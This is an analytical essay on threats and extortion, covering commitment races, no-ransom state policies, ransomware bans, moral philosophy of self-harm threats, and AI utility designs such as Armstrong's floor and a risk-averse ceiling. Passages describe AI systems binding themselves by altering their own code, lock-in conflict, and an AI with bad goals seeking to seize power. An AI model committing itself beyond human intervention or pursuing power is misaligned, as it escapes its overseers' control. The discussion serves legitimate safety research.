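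Mistakes matter most when the threatened harm is large. Suppose Alice would otherwise take $1,000 from Bob every year, and each threat she makes by mistake after he becomes a threat-ignorer costs him $10,000. He comes out ahead if she makes this mistake less than once in ten years. But if she threatens to torture a million hens, which he minds as much as losing $10 million, he comes out ahead only if she makes it less than once in ten thousand years. Ignoring threats is most dangerous for people whose values are easiest to threaten, because they still care just as much about the harm if it happens.

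The hens would suffer for a policy that Bob chose. The man on the island risks only his own life and that of the man threatening him, whereas a society that ignores threats may be risking the lives of hostages. *Rational Irrationality* (2005), a blog post on Parfit's cases, draws a parallel with morality, where a utilitarian might have good moral reasons to develop a character that will sometimes lead him to act wrongly, for example by saving his own child at the cost of many strangers' lives. Parfit called this blameless wrongdoing. A government whose refusal led to a massacre might offer the same defense, but it would be admitting that the refusal itself was wrong.

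### When both sides commit

The master on the island could still back off when he saw that his slave had changed. If he had made himself unable to back off at the same moment, neither man could have given way. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that agents may have strong incentives to get into this position.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and give in themselves when a threat is credible. Whoever commits first has a great advantage over such an agent. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to commit before learning what the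 other has done, which means committing before thinking very much. If both throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

Agents can end up in the same trap when they only mean to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to resist and punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, another standard formula for a fair division, as its threshold. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

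The two formulas can differ by a lot. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 acres and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets 50 acres. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could hope for, so the first gets about 67 acres and the second about 33. If each has committed to the formula that favors it, they demand about 117 acres in total, and each regards the other as the bully.

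People have partly avoided this problem because they are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't do it. An AI system might be able to commit itself by altering its own code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that such commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which would give people a reason to hand decisions over to machines. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

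A common reply is that a sensible agent would decide what demand is fair and refuse unfair ones with a probability that rises with their unfairness. Suppose Alice and Bob have $10 to divide, and both get nothing if Bob refuses Alice's demand. Bob thinks $5 each is fair, but Alice demands $6. If Bob accepts with a probability just under five sixths, Alice gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5. This removes her incentive to demand $6 without making it certain that both get nothing if she does.

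But this works only if Alice takes Bob's policy into account when she chooses her demand. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), points out that she may not. Bob chose his policy without looking at hers, because he didn't want her to exploit him, and she may have done the same. If she expected most people to give in, she may already have committed to demanding $6. DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he doesn't think this argument shows that they will.

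*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, disputes the need for haste. Each side has to settle its commitment before it looks at the other's, but until then it can think for as long as it likes. Both sides can also choose penalties that keep a small disagreement small. In the post's example, each side claims 51% of a pie. Each then destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *x* is the percentage each is left with,

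*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*),

so each ends up with 47%, a little less than if both had been modest. The same rule is much harsher when the claims overlap more. If each side claimed 60%, both would be left with 20%, and if each claimed two thirds, nothing would remain.

Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. A careful agent might make an exception and yield to opponents who had irreversibly committed themselves without knowing that anyone would yield. This exception seems harmless, because an opponent who didn't know about it can't have been encouraged by it. But if careful agents make it, those who commit blindly do best after all, and agents again have a reason to race to commit.

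The prospects are better when the parties lose only part of what they have in a clash. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) models two players who divide a surplus in every period, can pay to commit themselves to a demand, and start each negotiation from their past agreements. If their demands are incompatible, they lose that period's surplus. Pei proves that when the players are patient enough and commitment is cheap enough, the game has equilibria in which they lose almost nothing to conflict. They might still settle into a worse equilibrium, but unlike the two men on Parfit's island, they can survive a few clashes.

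## States that refuse to pay ransom

Governments that refuse to pay ransom accept in advance that they will lose some hostages. Unlike the Stoics, they still regard a citizen's death as an evil, and they know that paying would often bring the citizen home. They refuse because they expect kidnappers to seize fewer people if kidnapping doesn't pay.

The United States arrived at this policy almost by accident. In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and made demands that included the release of the man who had shot Senator Robert Kennedy. Asked about the demand by a reporter, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers heard this on the news and killed both Americans and a Belgian official a few hours later. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins,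 2018) describes how Nixon's reply became general policy. Jenkins has studied hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, since the 1970s.

### How refusal is meant to work

Suppose each abduction costs a gang $100,000, counting the risk of prison, and each ransom brings in $1 million. The gang profits if it gets paid more than one time in ten, so it has reason to target a country that pays for a quarter of its hostages but not one that pays for one in twenty.

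A policy of refusing to pay ransom protects only people who have not yet been kidnapped. Once a gang has a hostage, it has already put in most of the effort and taken most of the risk, and refusing to pay makes that hostage's position worse.

Governments also have reasons other than deterrence to refuse. Releasing prisoners undermines the courts, and kidnappers use ransoms to buy weapons. According to Jenkins, Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while guerrillas in Argentina could get as much from one kidnapping.

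Jenkins argues that a refusal to pay might not deter kidnappers who don't know about the policy, don't believe it, or don't care. A database at the University of Maryland lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of these kidnappings and had probably never heard of the policy. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118. Most of them seem to have been criminals who wanted cash and would take it from a family or an employer as readily as from a government.

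Other kidnappers want publicity or a shield against bombing. The jihadist group ISIS killed hostages partly to attract recruits. Such a group is not making a pure threat, because it benefits from the killing itself and may kill the hostage whatever the government's policy is.

### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The best evidence for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten "concessionaires" whose governments reportedly pay, such as France, Germany and Italy. Their model allows the underlying rate of kidnapping to shift at dates estimated from the data. They found that when terrorists won concessions, 64% to 87% more kidnappings followed in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more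 over 1978–2013.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It covered 1,185 Westerners taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. The largest groups were Americans (225), Italians (148), French (143) and British (137). The paper attributed kidnappings mainly to instability in places like Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

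Both findings could be right. The New America figures are totals, which are hard to interpret without knowing how many people from each country were within kidnappers' reach. If ten times as many Americans as Italians had been working in dangerous places, each Italian would have been more than six times as likely to be kidnapped. Jenkins notes that Americans are found all over the world, which may help explain why they top the list. Brandt and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following the same countries over time. But after 2001, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find. Their expansion there could have increased both kidnappings and ransoms, even if neither caused the other.

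The studies also disagree about whether kidnappers choose their victims by nationality. A US Treasury official said in 2012 that kidnappers seemed to avoid Americans and Britons because they expected no ransom. Jenkins cites a study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at the US military academy at West Point, which found that jihadists mostly took whoever happened to be within reach. Some gangs seize anyone they can and sell the captives to terrorist groups. If a group learns a hostage's nationality only after buying him, his government's policy may determine what happens to him without having influenced his capture.

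Secret payments make this harder to measure. European governments deny paying, though a Council on Foreign Relations commentary finds plenty of evidence that they do. In the data Brandt and colleagues used, someone made concessions in 10.7% of American cases between 2001 and 2013, compared with 23.8% of cases from countries that make concessions. At the American rate, the gang in the example above would still roughly break even. So these data compare countries whose hostages bring a reward fairly often with countries whose hostages do so less often, and can't show what would happen if nobody ever paid.

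Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused to make concessions. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas turned to companies, and ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. In all three countries, kidnapping declined when the authorities crushed the groups responsible, often by brutal means.

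Judging by the record, a group that gets paid will probably kidnap more people, but one country's refusal to pay seems to protect its own citizens only weakly while kidnappers can collect from someone else.

### What the hostages pay

In New America's data, Americans made up about a fifth of Western hostages but 41 of the 90 murdered by their captors. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81% of those from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. ISIS murdered three of the four Americans it held in Syria, and the fourth died in captivity. It released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages.

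Ransom policy can't explain the whole gap, because jihadists had other reasons to kill citizens of the countries that were bombing them. France provides a partial test of the policy's effect. In 2010 its government resolved to pay less often and attempt more rescues, and 12 of the 16 French deaths in the data came after the first of those rescues failed. But at least five of those 12 hostages died during rescue attempts or in reprisal for them, and France never stopped paying altogether.

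Combining the two studies gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. Suppose terrorists seize 100 citizens of a country that refuses to pay, and 25 go free, the same share as for the Americans. If the country paid instead, the highest estimate by Brandt and colleagues implies that terrorists would seize 187. With 81% of those going free, about 36 would not come home, compared with 75 under refusal. Refusing would spare 87 people a kidnapping, but about 40 more would never return. This overstates the difference in losses, since some captors who hated Americans would not have freed them even for a ransom. Still, on these figures, refusal would lose fewer hostages than paying only if less than about 36% of those seized died or stayed captive.

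A government might defend refusing ransom by saying that future hostages, though still unidentified, matter as much as present ones. It could add that each traveler would have agreed to the policy before setting out, because it made everyone safer. That is a good argument if the policy lowers a traveler's chance of being kidnapped and never returning. The calculation suggests that it may not. If it doesn't, the government is asking hostages to die for a policy they would have had reason to reject.

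It would then have to appeal to the safety of other people, such as the victims of terrorist attacks funded by ransoms. Groups vary in how much they rely on ransom money. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, a press release about the study, puts ransoms at no more than 4% of ISIS's income in 2014, but the Council on Foreign Relations commentary calls them an important source of funds for groups in the Sahel and northern Nigeria.

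Countries that pay and countries that refuse also make things worse for each other. Jenkins points out that a group may kill hostages it can't ransom in order to put pressure on governments that might pay for the rest. An American's death can therefore make the threat to a French hostage more credible. Each ransom, in turn, makes kidnappers less likely to believe governments that say they will never pay.

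### Exceptions

According to an article in War on the Rocks, President Reagan declared in 1985 that America would never make concessions to terrorists. His administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to get American hostages in Lebanon freed. Some came home, but kidnappers there seized more people, which left them with hostages to trade.

The United States made other exceptions openly and had reasons for them. It exchanged prisoners with the Taliban for a captured soldier because it regarded this as an ordinary wartime exchange. It also let other governments make concessions for Americans, and let families and companies pay. Officials warned at least two families of ISIS hostages that they might be prosecuted for paying, but President Obama confirmed in 2015 that the government would not prosecute families for this. Jenkins thinks these distinctions make sense only in light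 of American history. A kidnapper who sees an American go free after secret talks may reasonably conclude that somebody paid.

Jenkins took part in cases that ended in ransom, and sees no contradiction in opposing government payments. His position is humane, but it weakens deterrence, because a kidnapper has little reason to care that the government won't pay if he expects the hostage's employer to.

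### Italy freezes the family's money

An Italian law of March 1991 required magistrates to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim and close relatives to stop them from paying ransom. Magistrates had previously done this at their own discretion. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted 688 ransom kidnappings in Italy between 1968 and 2012. The average fell from 46 a year between 1974 and 1984 to about ten a year between 1985 and 1994, so most of the decline came before the law.

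Barbieri and Mete give more weight to policing, harsher prison terms and political pressure. They think it highly likely that ransoms were still paid after 1991, some from secret state funds. One reason was the publicity around cases like that of Cesare Casella, whom kidnappers held for 743 days from January 1988. His mother went to Calabria and sat in chains in the main square of Locri, near where she thought he was being held. Opposition parties attacked the government as weak, and ministers took a hard line in public. But ministers also feared how voters would react if well-known victims died, and Barbieri and Mete suspect that officials kept secret channels to the kidnappers open.

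The law may have changed how kidnappers worked. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) examined 134 kidnappings in Sardinia from 1960 to 2010. After the law, kidnappings tended to be either very short or very long. A gang could settle within days, before the authorities froze any assets, or wait months while relatives quietly borrowed from friends. But only about one in eight cases came after the law, and the study left out hostages who died, so it can't show whether the law led to more deaths. The paper also cites the objection that such laws punish the victims rather than the criminals.

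Harsher punishment for kidnappers can also endanger hostages. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) reports that hostage deaths in Italy became more common when the penalty for kidnapping went up. A kidnapper who already faced a very long sentence had less to lose by committing murder. The trend reversed after Italy also raised the penalty for murder.

### Banning ransomware payments

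Ransomware gangs take data hostage instead of people, usually by locking an organization's files and demanding money to unlock them. In January 2025 the British government proposed banning public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) reported that 72% of respondents to a consultation supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organizations it covered. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures measure opinion among interested parties and are not evidence that a ban would work.

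Several respondents wanted exceptions where not paying would have severe consequences, as in schools and hospitals. But an exception for hospitals would give gangs a reason to attack hospitals. Respondents also warned that criminals would shift to any part of the economy the payment rules did not cover, much as Argentina's guerrillas shifted to companies.

On December 3, 2026, the UK government said it would go ahead with its ban on ransomware payments. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026) lists schools, councils and hospitals among those the ban will cover, and its summary mentions no exemption for them. Martin's *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026) reports that ministers plan to enact the ban through a forthcoming National Security Bill. They have dropped a plan to make victims obtain a license before paying.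 Organizations outside the ban will have to disclose a payment only after making it, when officials can no longer stop it. Medium and large organizations will have to report attacks within 72 hours. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government still lacked a full picture of ransomware incidents, which will make it hard to tell whether the ban reduces them.

A legal ban should be more credible than a hospital's own promise not to pay, because a manager who faces punishment for paying can truthfully say that the law forbids it. Her patients bear the risk. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* reports that an attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result. If a gang shut down a children's hospital and the ban stopped the hospital from paying to recover its files, ministers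 would face the same kind of pressure as the Italian government did over Casella.

### From kidnappers to rival states

A rival state would differ from most kidnappers in ways that favor refusal. It would know exactly which country it was threatening and would probably study that country's policy before making a demand. It might also have no easier target, because it would have only a few rivals.

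But the record gives no reason to expect refusal alone to be enough. Arresting kidnappers and breaking up their gangs seems to have reduced kidnapping more than refusing to pay them did, and no police force can arrest a powerful state. Kidnappers also took about eight Americans a year, so the United States could lose several hostages and still hope that its policy would save more people over time. A country facing one rival that threatens a whole city doesn't have a series of cases in which to make up for a loss. Its government would also find it harder to stick to a policy of refusal, since the Reagan administration broke its own rule for a handful of hostages in Lebanon and a rival could threaten millions of people.

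## Threats by people to harm themselves

A hostage can reasonably complain if her government lets her die for the sake of a policy, because she did nothing to put herself in danger. A man who threatens to kill himself seems to have less reason to complain if his demand is refused. In *What we owe to hypocrites* (2016), the philosopher Johann Frick describes Jones, a single man with no friends or dependents, who comes to your door with a pistol and credibly threatens to kill himself unless you pay him $20. Jones is rational and doesn't especially need the money.

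Frick thinks you must pay when someone threatens to harm themselves, but others think you may refuse. If the others are right, people could refuse some threats without caring less about the harm or training themselves to ignore threats, because morality never required them to give in.

### Why Frick thinks you must pay

Frick argues that it is wrong not to prevent an awful outcome when we can do so with a trivial sacrifice and nothing else of comparable moral importance is at stake. Utilitarians, who think people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, would agree, and Frick thinks everyone else should too. Anyone who doubts that a sane man would threaten to harm himself for his own gain can imagine that Jones wants the money for his church.

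This is a problem for contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Contractualists test a principle by asking what objections individuals could raise to it on their own behalf. If a principle lets people turn Jones away, only Jones could object, since nobody depends on him. His objection would have to be that the principle leaves him in danger of death, but he creates that danger himself by holding the gun.

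The philosopher G. A. Cohen used kidnapping to show that whether an argument works can depend on who makes it. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), a friend might tell a child's parents that they should pay because otherwise they won't get their child back. The kidnapper can't justify his demand that way, since he is the one keeping the child from them. *Justice for We but Not for Me* (2009), a blog post on Cohen, points out that paying may be prudent even though nobody has to call it just.

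If Jones's objection fails for the same reason, contractualism allows you to close the door. Frick concludes that the theory leaves something out, because Jones's death would be bad whether or not anyone was in a position to complain about it. He thinks contractualists need to borrow this idea from theories that judge acts by their outcomes.

### Who is responsible for Jones?

In a 2024 reply in the journal *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, Frick's critics say they think that you may refuse, and that allowing this counts in contractualism's favor rather than against it. They require that Jones not be mentally ill, since otherwise you might well have to pay, and that he still be free to put the gun down after you refuse. They suspect that no sane person would make such a threat credibly, but they accept the case for the sake of argument.

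Jones's control over what happens does not seem to explain why you may refuse. If he threatened to shoot another man, Smith, instead of himself, he would control the outcome just as fully, yet Frick's critics think you should then pay the $20.

Jones having created the danger is also not enough to justify refusing to pay. In another case, he has locked himself into a bomb belt of his own design, which may go off unless you feed a $20 bill into the trigger. He alone is to blame, but he can no longer stop it. The critics think you should pay here as well, though they would pay more to save Smith.

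The critics' own explanation is that rational people have a special responsibility to look after themselves, and others have to take over only when someone faces real burdens or obstacles in doing so. Jones faces none, because he can simply put the gun away. The critics compare this to multiplying by zero, because the responsibility stays with him however terrible his death would be and however small the burden on you of preventing it. If you refuse and he shoots himself but survives, you must help, because a badly wounded man can't look after himself.

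The rule looks harsh when the demand is tiny. Suppose Jones threatens to jump into shark-infested water unless you do a silly dance. The critics say you may refuse, since he remains free not to jump. They also consider a case in which Jones makes no threat, but you somehow know he may kill himself unless you say a kind word to him. They say that in real life you would know this because he showed signs of illness, and you would then have to help, but you would have no such duty if he were merely being stubborn.

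Many people will find it hard to believe that a kind word could be optional when a life depends on it. A milder rule would discount the harm instead of ignoring it. Suppose you think a death is a thousand times as bad as losing a finger, but you give Jones's death one two-thousandth of its usual weight because he controls whether it happens. You would then have to do the dance, but you could refuse to cut off a finger for him. The discount would limit what Jones could demand, though he could still get small sums from you.

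A more serious weakness of both rules is that they protect you much less against a threatener who can no longer change his mind than against one who still can. If you may turn Jones away while he is free to back down but must pay once he isn't, he should put on the bomb belt before he knocks. The belt would make his threat more credible and also give you a duty to pay.

Frick's critics could close this gap by saying that Jones was free not to build the belt, so its consequences are his responsibility too. But then they would have to let him die in a case where they think you should save him, and they would find it hard to explain why you must help him after he has shot himself.

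### Protesters who risk their own lives

Some people who threaten to harm themselves have a just demand. Bonicalzi's editorial on recent work in moral philosophy, *Ethics and Practice* (2026), describes self-responsibility as the standard assumption about extortionists like Jones. In *Extortions, Threats To Self-Harm, and Resistance* (2026), the philosopher Ten-Herng Lai argues that this assumption may not apply to people resisting injustice, because oppression can itself be the kind of obstacle that stops people from looking after themselves. The target may also have already had a duty, before any threat was made, to do what the protesters demand. In such cases, the target can share responsibility for the harm.

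Lai's *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons* (2024) compares two protests. Environmental activists in Australia locked themselves to railway tracks to stop coal trains, and anti-abortion activists in Washington chained themselves together inside a clinic. If exporting coal is wrong and abortion is permissible, as Lai assumes for the sake of argument, the first group only gave a mining company another reason to do what it was already obliged to do. The second group made it wrong for patients to do something they had a right to do, because they could not get past without injuring someone.

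This exception should not worry a target that has behaved well. If a rival demands only what it is owed, a target that gives in loses nothing it was entitled to keep. But the two sides will often disagree about what is owed, and an extortionist can easily claim to be a victim of injustice.

### Is utilitarianism exploitable?

Frick's critics think that Jones is really a problem for utilitarians. They imagine a neighbor who threatens to smash his own expensive new car unless you mow his large lawn. The car is worth far more than an afternoon of your time, so if the threat is credible, utilitarianism seems to require you to mow the lawn. The critics find this absurd, because they think wrecking his own car would be his problem.

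In a more disturbing case, Jones threatens to kill himself unless you cut off your left little finger under local anesthetic. If his death would be a thousand times as bad as your losing the finger, a utilitarian should cut it off whenever the chance that Jones means it is above one in a thousand. Likewise, a childless couple might threaten suicide unless a single parent gives them her or his baby. If the child would do as well with the couple, their two deaths would probably outweigh the parent's loss. The critics do not rule out a moral duty to give up a finger, and they would be readier to accept one if Jones were going to kill Smith instead of himself.

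These cases support two objections to utilitarianism. The first is that the theory gives the wrong answer about the lawn and the finger. Anyone who feels sure of this has some evidence against the theory. The second is that people who believe the theory are easy to exploit. In Parfit's terms, this is a practical rather than an epistemic reason not to believe it, so it has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

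Utilitarians can answer both objections by considering the long-term effects of giving in. If you mow the lawn today, your neighbor may make another threat tomorrow to get his windows cleaned. Governments refuse to pay ransoms for a similar reason, so perhaps utilitarians should refuse to give in as well.

The critics give several reasons to doubt this. Someone could face a threat that he knows will never recur, and under the theory he should then pay. Even when more threats might follow, a payment mostly moves money from one person to another, so little welfare is lost. If thirty people in a row keep their $20 and Jones then shoots himself, they have saved $600, but a man has died. People like Jones may also be rare, because the threat is so dangerous to the person making it.

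Arithmetic supports the last point, at least for small demands. Suppose Jones values his life at $1 million and will certainly carry out his threat if anyone refuses. If he demands $20 each time, he gains on average only if fewer than about one person in 50,000 refuses.

But Jones could demand much more than $20. A utilitarian who also counts Jones's death as a $1 million loss, and is sure that Jones will carry out his threat, should pay even $900,000. The threat is then worth making if Jones thinks he has more than a 53% chance of being paid that much. The critics' example of the thirty refusals leaves out the much larger demands that utilitarians known to pay would attract. These demands give utilitarians a better reason to refuse than the original case suggests.

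They might do better to follow a rule. Rule utilitarians ask which rules would have the best results if people generally followed them. If everyone knew that the rule was to pay, more people would make threats like Jones's. Few would do so if the known rule was to refuse, though some of those who did would die. Frick's critics think it is very hard to say which rule would be better.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Act Utilitarianism, Rule Utilitarianism, Rebellion, Resistance* (2026) discusses a similar problem in the Trump administration's efforts in 2025 to make law firms and universities submit. A firm that considers only the likely results of its own decision may do best to settle, even if all the firms would have done better by resisting together. A shared rule against giving in might solve this problem, but Sunstein warns that it is not guaranteed to accomplish anything, and a firm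 that resists while the others settle may suffer for nothing.

### When someone else is the victim

Non-utilitarians can also be exploited through their morals. Lai adapts a case from the philosopher Simon Keller, in which a man wants to go on vacation and you refuse to look after his dog. He leaves it on your doorstep anyway, knowing that you think it wrong to let a dog die. Keller calls this moral blackmail. Colburn's *Moral Blackmail* similarly describes it as forcing someone to act by making every alternative morally unacceptable. It works on anyone who thinks the dog matters, whatever theory they hold, and best on people who take their duties seriously.

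Self-responsibility doesn't help here, because the dog can't look after itself, and neither can Smith. The critics' reply to Frick therefore doesn't protect against the most common kind of extortion, in which the threatener endangers someone else. The critics accept that you should pay $20 to save Smith, and the rule that lets you turn Jones away doesn't limit what he could demand for Smith's life.

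Neither Frick nor his critics discuss states, but their cases suggest how the rule would apply to one. Suppose a government says it will let its own people starve unless a neighboring country sends it $1 billion. The people who would starve are not the people making the decision, so they are in Smith's position, even though the country might seem to be threatening only itself, as Jones does. The neighbor could invoke self-responsibility only if the rulers threatened to starve themselves, or if adults freely volunteered and could stop whenever they liked.

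The same inference holds for a state that creates minds capable of suffering, perhaps as computer programs, and threatens to torment them. Creating these minds does not make them part of the state, just as a father who threatens his child is not threatening himself. Even if a ruler agreed to have copies of himself tormented, the copies might be unable to stop it once it began. They would then be like Jones in the bomb belt, who the critics think should be saved.

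Jones can threaten only one life, his own. A state that could easily create victims could threaten as many as it liked without suffering itself, as Alice could with her hens. Self-responsibility therefore rules out threats that require a great sacrifice to carry out, but not those that require the least.

The strictest form of contractualism would protect against threats that gain force from the number of victims, but a threat against a single person might still work. This form compares individual objections one at a time and never adds them up, so a million victims would have no stronger claim together than the worst-off of them has alone. The costs of paying would not add up either. In a country of 50 million people, $1 billion comes to $20 each, and no taxpayer's objection to losing $20 could outweigh one person's objection to being starved to death. To refuse, a contractualist would have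 to appeal to the people whom the threatener would target next if it got its money, whose objections could be just as strong.

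## Setting a limit on how bad an outcome can count

Another approach is to add up harms as usual until an outcome's total value falls to some very low level, then ignore any further harm. This is less drastic than refusing to add up victims' claims. Stuart Armstrong suggested it for AI systems in *Change utility, reduce extortion*, calling it a crude hack to use until there is a full solution to extortion.

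### Armstrong's floor

Armstrong supposes that designers have worked out which utility function, *U*, a friendly AI should maximize, and that *U* has no lower limit. A hostile AI could then threaten the friendly AI with arbitrarily bad outcomes. To prevent this, the designers look for a level *z* that *U* would fall below only if some AI deliberately pushed it there. Incompetence and indifference should not be enough, and the designers should be confident that chance won't be either. This puts *z* very low. In the discussion of his post, Armstrong said that even human extinction would be above it.

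The designers then replace *U* with

*U*′ = max(*U*, *z*).

Above *z* nothing changes. Below it, every outcome counts as exactly as bad as *z*.

Bob's hens illustrate how the limit works. Each painful death does him $10 of harm. Suppose we measure his utility in dollars, with his current situation at zero, and the worst accident he can foresee is a barn fire that kills 1,000 hens. Then *z* is −10,000.

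| Outcome | *U* | *U*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays Alice $1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| 1,000 hens die | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| 1 million hens die | −10,000,000 | −10,000 |

If Alice demands $1,000 and threatens a million hens, Bob with the limit pays only if he thinks the chance that she will act is above one in ten, rather than one in ten thousand. Alice also has no reason to threaten more than 1,000 hens, so far fewer die if she carries out a threat. Armstrong hoped the limit would reduce both the threatener's leverage and the damage when a threat fails.

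The limit does not weaken threats that fall below it. If Alice threatens to harm 1,000 hens and Bob is sure she will do it, he will still pay up to $10,000.

The floor also has to be set at the right level. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an epidemic that would kill a million hens, and a $5,000 vaccine would prevent it. The vaccine should be worth $1 million to Bob by his original values, but with the floor he thinks it is worth $1,000 and doesn't buy it. Designers would have to estimate how bad things could get by accident, and they would have little evidence about disasters worse than any that have happened.

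### Holding good things hostage

Armstrong's function has a floor but no ceiling, and a commenter on his post pointed out that taking away unlimited rewards could be as bad for an agent as unlimited punishment. Suppose Bob is about to open a sanctuary for hens that he values at $1 million, and Alice threatens to stop him unless he pays her $1,000. If she stops him, the world will be no worse than it is today, and so still well above the floor. But Bob will have lost something worth $1 million to him, so he should pay if he thinks the chance that she will carry out the threat is more than one in a thousand.

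A threatener could also wait until the target is doing well. Once the sanctuary has opened, Alice can threaten to close it and kill 1,000 hens as well, which would take Bob from $1 million down to −$10,000. Her leverage depends on the size of that drop, and the floor limits only where it ends. An AI looking after a flourishing civilization would have a great deal to lose even if the threat was only to kill everyone.

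One reply in the discussion of the post is that a target that has prospered may be better able to resist. Another is that it could anticipate the threat and stop growing before it has enough to be worth threatening. That needs no change of values, but Bob would go without his sanctuary so that Alice couldn't take it, like Berlin's country that gives up trade to be safe from embargoes. He could reasonably wait a few years if he expected to be able to defend the sanctuary later.

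The commenter suggested fixing this by adding an upper limit to the function. Someone replied that people would like unlimited good things, and that an AI whose utility stops rising at some level would almost certainly never get them anything better than that.

### Lesser and greater horrors

The floor's main moral cost appears once things are already terrible. Suppose Alice has started killing hens for reasons of her own, and 4,000 will die unless Bob spends a dollar, in which case only 2,000 will. With *U*′, both outcomes count as −10,000, so he has no reason to spend the dollar. (He has no reason to keep it either, because *U* covers everything he cares about, including his money.)

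As Armstrong points out, Bob still wants to get back above the floor, and this could make him reckless. Suppose that instead of saving 2,000 hens for certain, he could try a rescue that has a 1% chance of saving all 4,000. If it fails, Alice will kill 8,000. By his original values, the safe option is much better, since it is worth −20,000 and the rescue is worth −79,200 on average. With the floor, the safe option is worth −10,000 and the rescue −9,900 on average, so he attempts the rescue.

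Armstrong expected people to be unhappy about the flat part of the function, and he suggested a second version, *U*″, that still ranks worse outcomes below better ones. A threatener facing it would aim for one unit below the limit and go no further. One curve that behaves roughly like this, for *U* below *z*, is

*U*″ = *z* − 1 + *e*^(*U* − *z*).

Below *z*, the value keeps falling as outcomes get worse but never quite reaches *z* − 1. For Bob, everything worse than the barn fire now lies between −10,000 and −10,001. He will spend the dollar to save 2,000 hens, because he again prefers the lesser horror when he is sure what will happen. But he will still attempt the reckless rescue, because the differences between the horrors are too small to carry any real weight. He values the rescue at about −9,901 and the safe option at almost −10,001.

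A steeper slope below the floor gives harms there more weight, but it also gives Alice back some of her leverage. Suppose Bob counts each dollar of harm below the floor as ten cents. The safe option is then worth −11,000 and the rescue −16,830, so he correctly chooses the safe option. But a million dead hens now count as about −$1 million, and he will pay Alice's $1,000 if he thinks the chance that she will act is more than about one in a thousand. With the flat floor, the threshold was one in ten. She can also recover all her old leverage by threatening roughly ten times as many hens.

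I don't see how Bob can give the worst outcomes enough weight to make sensible decisions about them under uncertainty without also letting Alice exploit that weight by threatening him.

Armstrong argues that outcomes below *z* are so unlikely to happen by chance that having the wrong values there should hardly affect what the AI does. This is a fair answer about accidents if *z* is low enough, but it is less reassuring about cruelty, since the floor is meant for a world in which someone might cause such outcomes on purpose. If someone carried out a threat anyway, or a sadist did the same thing without making any demands, the victims would depend on an agent that treated their suffering and something far worse as nearly the same.

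### Adding a ceiling

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper by Thornley and MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to have a utility function with an upper limit. The purpose is different from Armstrong's. An AI that turned out to have bad goals might try to seize power, and the proposal would make it prefer a modest salary. If *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, the paper's main example is

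*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

This gives 0 for having nothing, 0.63 for $100, 0.993 for $500, and just under 1 for owning the universe. An AI that valued money this way would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of owning the universe. It would be hard to bribe, because once an offer reaches a few hundred dollars, only the chance of receiving it matters much.

A ceiling also protects against a threatener who waits for the target to get richer before making a threat. An AI with $500 has 0.993 to lose, and with a trillion dollars it would have only 0.007 more to lose.

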